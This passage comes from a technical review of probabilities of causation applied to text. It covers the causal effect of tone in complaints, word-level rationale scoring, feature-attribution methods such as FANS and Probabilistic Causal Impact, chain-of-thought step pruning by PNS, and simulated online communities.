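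The text itself also contains all of its confounders, so this guarantee alone does not explain the advantage of using the model's numbers. They are useful in practice because they already reflect the meaning of the words. Researchers need to learn only which numbers matter for the outcome, and do not have to retrain a language model on a few thousand examples. Imai and Nakamura usually keep only the 4,096 numbers for the last token (a word or part of one), and the guarantee does not strictly apply to these.

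Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, compared text representations using 75,324 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. They asked whether users whose posts had been censored were more likely to be censored again. They found that this was so using representations from inside two generative models, and also using Qwen3, a standard text representation with no guarantee of completeness. They found the opposite using Sentence-BERT, an older representation. The quality of the representation therefore seems to matter more than a guarantee of completeness.

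Knowing R does not restore positivity, because R reveals the tone as completely as the text does. Nor is it enough to randomly ask the model for polite or rude complaints, since it may also make the polite ones longer. Imai and Nakamura therefore learn a shorter summary, f(R), by minimising

Σ [Y − μ_A(f(R))]²

where μ_1 predicts the outcome for polite texts and μ_0 for rude ones. Only afterwards do they estimate the probability of politeness given f(R). They object to training the summary to predict the attribute, as Gui and Veitch's third output does, because this preserves the very information that destroys overlap. The objection is weaker against Gui and Veitch's own estimator, which adjusts only for the two outcome predictions, but the tone can still leak into those.

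f(R) may still contain information about the tone even when the third output is left out. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and a true effect of 1, a network of suitable size gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect 96.5% of the time. With a network that was too large, coverage fell to 76.0%. Even the suitable network had an average error of 1.7, larger than the true effect, so a single estimate could easily have had the wrong sign.

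### What has to change along with the tone

The method's main assumption is separability: the attribute can change while everything else that affects the outcome stays the same. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, explain that whether this holds depends partly on how researchers define the attribute. Anything that must change with the attribute is part of the treatment, and only what can stay the same is a confounder. For example, nobody can change a passage's ideological orientation without changing its framing and content, so the effect of ideology includes the effects of those changes.

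In a complaint, a threat to sue might be the difficult case. If a polite complaint can include such a threat, the threat is a possible confounder, and the researcher should compare polite and rude complaints that both contain one. If the researcher defines politeness to exclude threats, removing the threat is part of making the complaint polite. The two definitions can give different effects, and collecting more data will not reveal which one a customer had in mind.

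Separability also implies that every tone is possible with every version of the rest of the text. Imai and Nakamura suggest checking for estimated probabilities near 0 or 1. A more direct test is to have a person or a language model rewrite the texts, changing only the attribute, and collect new outcomes.

Imai and Nakamura applied the method to an experiment in which 1,886 people rated biographies of political candidates on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The organisers had assigned the biographies at random, so nothing about the readers could confound the comparison. Imai and Nakamura counted a biography as military if it contained "military", "veteran" or "army", so they would also have counted one that described a "veteran legislator". Only 362 of the 5,291 ratings were of biographies counted as military.

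| Method | Effect of military background | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | 4.9 points | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Outcome predictions only | −4.3 points | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| Gui and Veitch | 45.7 points | 33.7 to 57.7 |

An effect of 46 points on a 100-point scale is hard to believe. For the two older methods, every estimated probability of a military background was below 0.01 or above 0.99, so there was almost no overlap. Imai and Nakamura's estimate is more plausible and is in the same direction as the original study's, but the true effect is unknown. In simulations, their method did well when separability held, but all the methods did badly when the attribute and the confounder were topics that shared most of their typical words.

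The position of an attribute may matter as well. "Please" in the first line of a complaint might work differently from "please" after a page of insults. Nakamura and Imai estimate effects sentence by sentence, but earlier sentences may almost determine what comes next, which again threatens positivity. They therefore do not switch the attribute on or off, but multiply its odds by a factor δ:

q = δp / (δp + 1 − p)

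where p is the usual probability that a sentence has the attribute, given which earlier sentences had it. If p is 0.2 and δ is 2, q is one third. When they applied this to arguments for supporting the Hong Kong protests, the effect of mentioning earlier US commitments depended on where in the text they appeared. However, doubling the odds of a polite sentence is a different change from removing politeness, so its effect does not give PN for a polite complaint.

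### From an average effect to one reply

Gui and Veitch's 20 points are an average over polite complaints. PN is about a narrower group, the polite complaints that received a quick reply. Let r be the share of polite complaints that did so. If the adjustment removed all confounding, the same complaints would have had a quick-reply rate of r − 0.2 with a rude tone, and

0.2/r ≤ PN ≤ min[1, (1.2 − r)/r]

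This is PN for tone alone, with the rest of the text held fixed. The answer depends heavily on r:

| Quick replies to polite complaints (r) | Bounds on PN | PN if politeness never slows a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.67–1 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.33–1 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.22–0.33 | 0.22 |

So the same average effect can mean that politeness probably caused the quick reply or that it probably did not. The data guarantee a PN above one half only if r is below 40%.

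The rest of the text can narrow the interval, as covariates did in earlier examples. In the invented complaints, r is 58%, and the bounds on PN without the topic are 0.34 to 1. Politeness can help at most 30% of the billing complaints, because only 30% would fail to get a quick reply if rude. It can help at most 50% of the fraud complaints, because no more than 50% get a quick reply when polite. Weighting these limits by each topic's share of the polite complaints gives an overall limit of 46%, so PN is at most 0.46/0.58, or 0.79.

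Monotonicity would reduce this interval to its lower end, 0.34, but it requires that a polite tone never slow a reply, which is hard to believe. An employee who sorts complaints by urgency might answer an angry customer first, and a manager might hurry to calm someone who seems likely to go to the press. In the invented figures, politeness could have prevented a quick reply for up to 26% of polite customers, as long as it produced one for another 46%. Monotonicity would be refuted if, for any topic, polite complaints got quick replies less often than impolite ones after adjustment for everything else.

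For the candidates' biographies, the average effect is even less informative about PN. A rise of 4.9 points could come from small changes in every rating or large changes in a few. As with birth weights, researchers would first have to choose a threshold, such as a rating of at least 60.

Researchers could rule out confounding by writing a polite and a rude version of each complaint and sending the company one of them, chosen at random. This would still give only bounds on PN, and the bounds would apply only to whatever the rewriting changed.

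### Choosing words by their probability of causation

The methods above estimate the effect of an attribute that someone has named. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, instead search for the words in a document that determine its label. They build on systems that select a small part of a text, called a rationale, and predict the label from that part alone. These systems can select the wrong words when different parts of a text are correlated. For example, a beer that smells bad often tastes bad too, so comments on its taste also predict its aroma rating.

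Zhang and colleagues imagine a reader who marks the important words in a text and then chooses a label using only those words. Let z_j record whether the reader marked word j, and z_−j the choices for all the other words. The conditional PNS of word j is the probability that, for this text, the label would be y with the actual choice for word j and something else with the opposite choice, while all the other choices stay the same. Their theorem gives the lower bound

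conditional PNS ≥ max{0, P(y | z_j, z_−j, X) − P(y | opposite of z_j, z_−j, X)}

and shows that under monotonicity this difference, without the zero, is the exact value. If the marked words of a complaint give a 70% chance of a quick reply, and the same words without "please" give 55%, the score for "please" is at least 0.15.

The theorem requires that nothing outside the text affect both the reader's marks and the label, which Zhang and colleagues express as the text containing all the information. They do not list positivity among their assumptions, although the formula needs it. If a reader would always mark "please" in this complaint, there are no cases of the same complaint with "please" unmarked. The training data do not record a reader's marks. Instead, the method chooses words with its own selector, masks one of them, and uses its own predictor for both probabilities. The score therefore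 describes how the predictor responds to a masked word, and a person's response only if the predictor imitates that person well.

A word can also have a low score because another word would have been enough to produce the label. One beer review in the paper includes both "not drinkable" and "unbelievably bad". If either phrase alone would produce a negative label, masking only one leaves the label unchanged, as with the two riflemen who both shot the prisoner. Zhang and colleagues found that the average score fell as they selected more words, and they advise comparing methods only when their rationales are the same length.

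They score a whole rationale by the geometric mean of its words' scores, so one useless word should lower the rationale's score sharply. But during training they add 1 to each word's score before taking the logarithm. This penalizes useless words much less than the definition does, although they state that the choice of constant does not affect the result. For example, two words that score 0.1 each have a higher geometric mean than two that score 0.9 and 0.01, but after adding 1 to each score, the second pair's mean is clearly higher.

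They tested the method on beer reviews in which people had marked the words about each aspect. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the selected words match the marked ones. VIB, an existing method, has the same penalty for selecting many words but no causal score.

| Aspect | With causal score | VIB | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 28.0 | 26.8 | 26.7 |
| Aroma | 39.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
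| Palate | 26.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

The comparison with VIB is more informative than most tests of learned features because it removes the probability of causation and changes almost nothing else. Only the gain for aroma is clearly larger than the variation between runs. One of the other methods also improved when Zhang and colleagues gave it a lower learning rate or less training.

In a second test, the researchers added a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review, so that the punctuation matched the label 80% of the time. For aroma, the causal method selected the added mark in 37.9% of validation reviews, compared with 97.6% for VIB and 40.3% for the best alternative. For palate, the figures were 3.0%, 23.2% and 7.2%. The causal score helps avoid an irrelevant clue, though for aroma a method without it did almost as well.

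If a method picks out the same words that people marked, that shows it can find comments about aroma, but it doesn't show that those comments caused the label. The labels come from the ratings of the people who drank the beer. The beer's smell caused both the rating and the words, so changing a word in the review afterwards would not have changed the rating, and the word's PN would be zero. The imagined reader would fit the data better if the ratings had come from someone who read the review but had never tasted the beer.

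Even if someone else had rated the beer from the review alone, masking a word may leave text that no one would write. Masking "not" in "not drinkable" leaves "drinkable", which someone might write but which means the opposite. Masking "drinkable" leaves only "not", and no collection of reviews can show how a person would rate a beer from that word. The predictor is trained on selected words, so it handles such fragments routinely, but people do not read reviews this way. Researchers could replace the word instead of masking it, but PN would then depend on the replacement, since a reader might still give a negative rating to "not bearable" and a positive one to "not bad".

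## Explaining a model's own output, 2021 to 2026

Masking a word in a beer review shows how a trained predictor responds, which may differ from how a human reader would respond. People often want to understand the predictor itself. For example, an engineer may want to know why a classifier output "dog", or a customer why a bank's software refused a loan.

The cause of a model's output and the cause of an outcome in the world can differ. Suppose a classifier trained on the 950 photographs in which every dog stands on a lawn learns to detect grass. If someone removes the lawn from a dog photograph, the classifier's output changes but an annotator's label does not. The lawn's PN is then 1 for the output and 0 for the label.

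### Two runs of the same model

As with the CPNS method, a researcher can run a deterministic classifier on a photograph with and without the lawn and see both potential outcomes, so they need no assumptions about confounding or monotonicity. The classifier produces an output even for an image of pure static, which no annotator has labeled.

The researcher still has to choose what replaces the lawn. Suppose a classifier gives points for the animal and the background, and outputs "dog" if the total is at least 5. In one photograph, the dog gets 3 points and the lawn gets 3.

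| Replacement for the lawn | Background points | Total | PN for the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Carpet | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Pavement | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Random: pavement 60% of the time, carpet 40% | 2 or 1 | 5 or 4 | 0.4 |

Each of the four answers is correct for the replacement it assumes. A grey rectangle is easy to insert, but the classifier's training images may not have included one, so its output may depend more on how unusual the picture is than on the missing grass.

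Changing an entry on a form also differs from changing the person it describes. Suppose a bank's software approves anyone who earns at least $40,000 and ignores education. Adding a degree to a rejected applicant's form doesn't change the decision, so PN for that entry is 0. But a real degree might have raised the applicant's income to at least $40,000, so PN for not having one may be well above 0. The software gives a decision for any income, but it cannot show what this applicant would have earned with a degree. To estimate that, the researcher needs a causal model of the applicants and again faces confounding and the missing counterfactual.

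*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods from 2021 for explaining a model's output. LEWIS, by Sainyam Galhotra, Romila Pradhan and Babak Salimi, starts from a causal graph and a record of past inputs and decisions. It computes scores for necessity, sufficiency and both together, in a whole population or a subgroup. It then uses the scores to suggest what people could change to get a different decision. The other method, by Watson and others, scores single features and groups of features. It finds the smallest groups that are sufficient for a prediction and ranks features by how necessary they are.

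### FANS and the limits of resetting features

Many explanation methods reset features to a baseline, such as zero, and measure how much the output changes. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss a relevant feature. In the paper's example, a model outputs "yes" if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). No combination of resets makes x₁ − x₂ greater than 1, so the output is always "no". The first feature therefore gets the same score as the third, which the model ignores.

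The FANS method also tests other inputs that resemble the original in the feature of interest. For one such input, (1, −0.5, 1), the first feature minus the second is 1.5, so the output is "yes". Resetting the first feature lowers the difference to 0.5 and changes the output. Resetting the third feature never changes the output.

FANS applies PN and PS to resetting features. For inputs whose output changed when the method reset the chosen features, PN is the probability that resetting the other features instead would have left the output unchanged. For inputs whose output stayed the same when the method reset the other features, PS is the probability that resetting the chosen ones would have changed it. The "two stages" of the test are collecting inputs that fit the condition and then applying the opposite reset. FANS combines PN and PS into PNS with the usual weights.

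This PN can differ greatly from the PN of the feature. Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" only if a picture shows both a head and a body. In a picture with both, each part has a PN of 1 in Pearl's sense. But resetting either one changes the output, so FANS's PN for each would be 0 if its resets were complete. FANS's PN rises to one half only because FANS resets each chosen feature half the time, so half of the alternative resets do nothing.

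Chen and colleagues tested FANS on three image collections and three graph collections. It had the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons on images. On Citeseer, a graph collection, removing the features it selected changed 76% of predictions, compared with 52% for the next best method. Most of the measures in these tests also work by altering inputs, so they depend on the choice of replacement. Only one collection, made of synthetic graphs, came with a known correct explanation. On that collection, FANS had a recall of 0.58 for the true features, lower than two older methods, which had 0.62 and 0.60.

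### Probabilistic Causal Impact

PN compares the outcome with and without a cause but leaves out the route from cause to outcome, as with Pearl's lamp and its two switches. In September 2026 Urbaniak and colleagues proposed Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), a score that includes the route. In their example, a bank checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan. As a man she would have failed the credit check, and as a woman with good credit she would still have been refused, so neither change alone gets her the loan. But the bank never checked her credit, so her gender seems to be the cause.

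Under Joseph Halpern's definition of actual causation, Alice's gender caused the loan denial and her credit did not. The definition tests a possible cause by changing it while holding some other facts fixed. If Alice were a man and it stayed true that she did not fail a credit check, she would get the loan. Changing her credit would not get her the loan, whichever facts are held fixed. However, the definition gives only a yes or no, and a researcher applying it may have to search all 2^n sets of the n facts that could be held fixed.

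PCI replaces the search with an average. The researcher chooses a distribution over sets of candidate causes and facts to hold fixed, a distribution over alternative values, and a rule for scoring outcomes. A computer then repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw the random noise in the causal model.
2. Draw a set of candidate causes to change and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
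3. Draw alternative values for the candidate causes.
4. Run the model twice with the same noise, once with the actual values of the candidate causes and once with the alternatives.
5. Score the two outcomes.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a pair scores 1 if the actual values reproduce the outcome and the alternatives change it, and 0 otherwise. With one yes-or-no candidate and nothing held fixed, the average is PNS. For a numerical outcome, Urbaniak and colleagues suggest

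score = |outcome with alternatives − actual outcome| − |outcome with actual values − actual outcome|

If a candidate cause is numerical, alternatives too close to its actual value are excluded. This makes the choice of replacement explicit, but the researcher still has to choose the minimum distance.

They then make the bank's rules random. It now checks 20% of women and 90% of men and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It accepts 5% of men who fail the check and turns down 10% of women who pass. The table shows Alice's chance of getting the loan after each change:

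| Change | Nothing held fixed | Result of the check held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.5% | 71% |
| Credit | 18% | 0% |
| Both | 90% | 71% |

The single changes in the first column are the PNS values, which rank credit above gender. PCI averages all four cells that involve a feature, which gives 59% for gender and 45% for credit. By definition, it then multiplies each average by two thirds, the chance that a randomly drawn set includes that feature. Urbaniak and colleagues report scores of 0.263 and 0.199, which include this factor twice, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

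Gender ranks first only if the researcher holds the result of the check fixed in more than about 16% of the draws. Alice can still use PNS to find which single change would have given her a better chance, which is the one with a PNS of 18% rather than 4.5%.

Pearl's method can also update the noise on the fact that the bank never checked her credit, which gives a PN of 0 for credit and about 0.04 for gender. This ranks gender above credit, as intuition suggests, but gender still looks almost irrelevant because a man with bad credit would nearly always fail the check. Gender gets a large score only when the check result is held fixed.

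### How PCI compares with actual causation

PCI's test gives every actual cause a positive score if the distributions are chosen suitably. A researcher can recover Halpern's verdicts exactly by keeping the sets with positive scores and discarding any that contain a smaller set with a positive score. The size of a score is harder to interpret.

Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate this with a desert traveller whose two enemies act separately. One poisons his water and the other empties his canteen. If he drinks before the canteen is emptied and dies of poison, only the poisoner caused his death under Halpern's definition. The PCI scores are 1/3 for the poisoner and 5/24 for the other enemy. If the poison is fatal only 10% of the time, the poisoner's score falls to 5/24, even when the poison did kill the traveller. Urbaniak and colleagues consider the lower score appropriate for an unreliable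 method of murder.

But the calculation does not use the 10%, because it fixes the noise so that the poison works. The score falls because the new model adds a variable for whether the poison was fatal, which changes the weights on the facts that PCI holds fixed. The score would fall by the same amount if the poison were fatal 99% of the time. PCI scores are therefore hard to compare between models that describe the same events in different levels of detail.

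### Experiments and cost

Urbaniak and colleagues tested PCI's speed on a puzzle with many pairs of stone-throwers. In each pair, one thrower's stone pre-empts the other's. With a limit of one hour, an exact search for actual causes timed out at 17 variables, with about 65,000 combinations to check. PCI reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings. It picked the right thrower more than 85% of the time up to at least about 60 variables, compared with 50% for guessing. Holding facts fixed raised average accuracy from 86% to 94%. The puzzle suited sampling because the pairs were independent and many different sets of facts held fixed revealed the same cause.

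An experiment on a simulated epidemic compared how a lockdown and a mask mandate affected the number of further infections after the peak. A large number was about equally likely under either policy alone, but the lockdown's PCI score was roughly twice the mandate's. This ratio exaggerates the difference because the scoring rule subtracts about 6.6 from each policy's average effect. Changing the lockdown moved the outcome by 8.3 people on average and changing the mandate moved it by 7.5, which leaves scores of 1.7 and 0.9. The lockdown still scored higher in 18 of 20 versions of the epidemic.

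The largest test used a working model of house prices trained on millions of data points. Scoring 50 properties took about an hour on ordinary hardware. PCI spread responsibility over many variables, while SHAP, a popular method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the model's features, assigned most of the responsibility to a few. No one knows how responsibility should be divided for this model, so the test shows only that PCI can run at that scale.

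In the worst case, a cause shows up only when one particular set of facts is held fixed, and sampling takes as many runs as an exact search. PCI also requires a complete causal model, including the noise, which is easy to provide if the model is the bank's own program. If researchers learned the model from data, the score describes the learned model, and other models that fit the same data may give different scores. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from a score when the model is wrong.

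### Which reasoning steps does an answer need?

Language models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) to remove unnecessary steps from the chain. They replace a step with a corrupted version, have a model continue from there, and check whether the model still gets the right answer. A step's PNS is the probability that the full chain gives the right answer and the corrupted one does not.

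If the full chain always gives the right answer, then

PNS = 1 − (success rate after the step is corrupted)

If the full chain always succeeds, a success rate of 30% after corrupting a step gives a PNS of 0.7. This requires no assumption about prevention, because corruption cannot turn failure into success when the full chain never fails. If the full chain succeeded only 90% of the time, Tian and Pearl's bounds would put PNS between 0.6 and 0.7. Yu and colleagues check the full chain only once, so some chains that occasionally fail will pass.

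The procedure goes through the steps in order, generates several continuations for each, and drops any step whose PNS is below a threshold. The continuations must differ in meaning from the original so that the model cannot restore the missing step. A step's PNS depends on the model that continues the chain, because a strong model may do without a step that a weaker one needs.

With one pair of settings, the procedure cut solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on average, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The procedure has access to the correct answers, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence of its value. A better test is whether the shortened solutions help models with new problems. When Yu and colleagues put them in prompts as examples for the model DeepSeek-V3, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, rose from 93.2% to 96.2%, and its solutions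 shrank from 599 words to 137. A prompt that asked for only a few key words per step cut solutions to 31 words, but accuracy was only 55.6%. With the shortened examples, Qwen-2.5-72B's solutions to the same problems also shrank, from 282 words to 197, but its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.2%.

They also trained three small models on 1,229 chains, either in full or after pruning. The results on MATH-500 were:

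| Model | Before training | Full chains | Pruned chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4%, 1,442 words | 81.6%, 1,457 words | 78.2%, 912 words |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 84.6%, 1,325 words | 82.8%, 1,446 words | 91.7%, 1,041 words |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8%, 1,744 words | 59.8%, 2,043 words | 86.7%, 1,031 words |

Training on pruned chains always shortened solutions, but the first model was more accurate when trained on full chains. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, training on pruned chains left all three models' accuracy unchanged and shortened their solutions by 26% to 59%. The training experiment did not include chains shortened by another rule, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from PNS and how much from brevity.

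### When the output is random

Language models usually draw each word at random, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time if the prompt contains "please" and 40% of the time if it doesn't. It answers "yes" to a prompt with "please", then "no" when someone deletes the word and runs it again. The answer may have changed because of the deletion or because of the new random draw. These are the same rates as in the headache trial, so on their own they allow any PN from one third to 1.

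Unlike Ann's doctor, a researcher can record the random numbers and reuse them, as PCI does when it runs both versions with the same noise. The researcher can then see both potential outcomes, but PN now depends on how the software turns a random number into a word.

Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and assigns part of that range to each answer in alphabetical order. With "please", numbers below 0.4 give "no" and the rest give "yes". Without it, numbers below 0.6 give "no". Removing "please" therefore changes the answer from "yes" to "no" only for numbers from 0.4 to 0.6, so PN is 0.2/0.6, or one third. Now suppose the software puts the likelier answer first. Numbers below 0.6 then give "yes" with "please" and "no" without it, so PN is 1. If the software instead draws a new number when "please" is removed, PN is 0.6, the value that Beckers's nondeterministic models would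 assign.

A user who sees only the answers cannot tell these programs apart. Holding the draws fixed therefore determines PN for one particular program, but the model's probabilities alone do not determine it. In longer texts, the match between the two runs also becomes arbitrary once they differ by a word, because the later random numbers apply to different sentences. Yu and colleagues' formula avoids the problem when its condition holds, since a chain that always succeeds gives the right answer for every draw.

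### Simulated communities and real ones

Some researchers use language models to simulate people and want to draw conclusions about real people from the results. In *From Plausible to Causal* (April 2026), Goyal, Wang and colleagues proposed using PN and PS to test policies in simulated online communities. They borrow the approach from climate attribution, where researchers also simulate what would have happened under conditions nobody observed. A moderator needs PN to find out whether one comment made a discussion turn hostile, while a platform designer needs PS to choose a policy.

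In their invented example, a program replies to the first uncivil message in a discussion and tries to calm people down. Of the simulated discussions, 30% escalate to severe harassment without the program and 8% escalate with it. The cause here is the program's absence. The researcher decides which runs include the program, so there is no confounding. If its absence never prevents escalation,

PN = 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73

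PS = 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24

So 73% of the discussions that escalated without the program would have stayed civil with it (PN), and 24% of those that stayed civil with it would have escalated without it (PS). Goyal and colleagues recognise that some users might find the program patronising and become more hostile. In that case the two figures are only lower bounds, and PN could be as high as 1 and PS as high as 0.33. Researchers could look for such reactions by running each discussion many times with and without the program, since a single pair of runs may differ only because the simulated users' words are random.

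Goyal and colleagues require the simulator to match the real escalation rates, both with and without the program, before a claim can carry over to real people. If the real rate with the program were 15% instead of 8%, the lower bound on PN would fall from 0.73 to 0.5. Even if both rates match, only the bounds carry over, unless researchers also assume monotonicity for the real users.

Goyal and colleagues recommend comparing the simulated and measured effects of policies that platforms have already tried, such as bans and explanations for removed posts. But a simulator is most useful for untried policies, and researchers can judge its predictions about those only by how well it predicted the effects of policies that have been tried.
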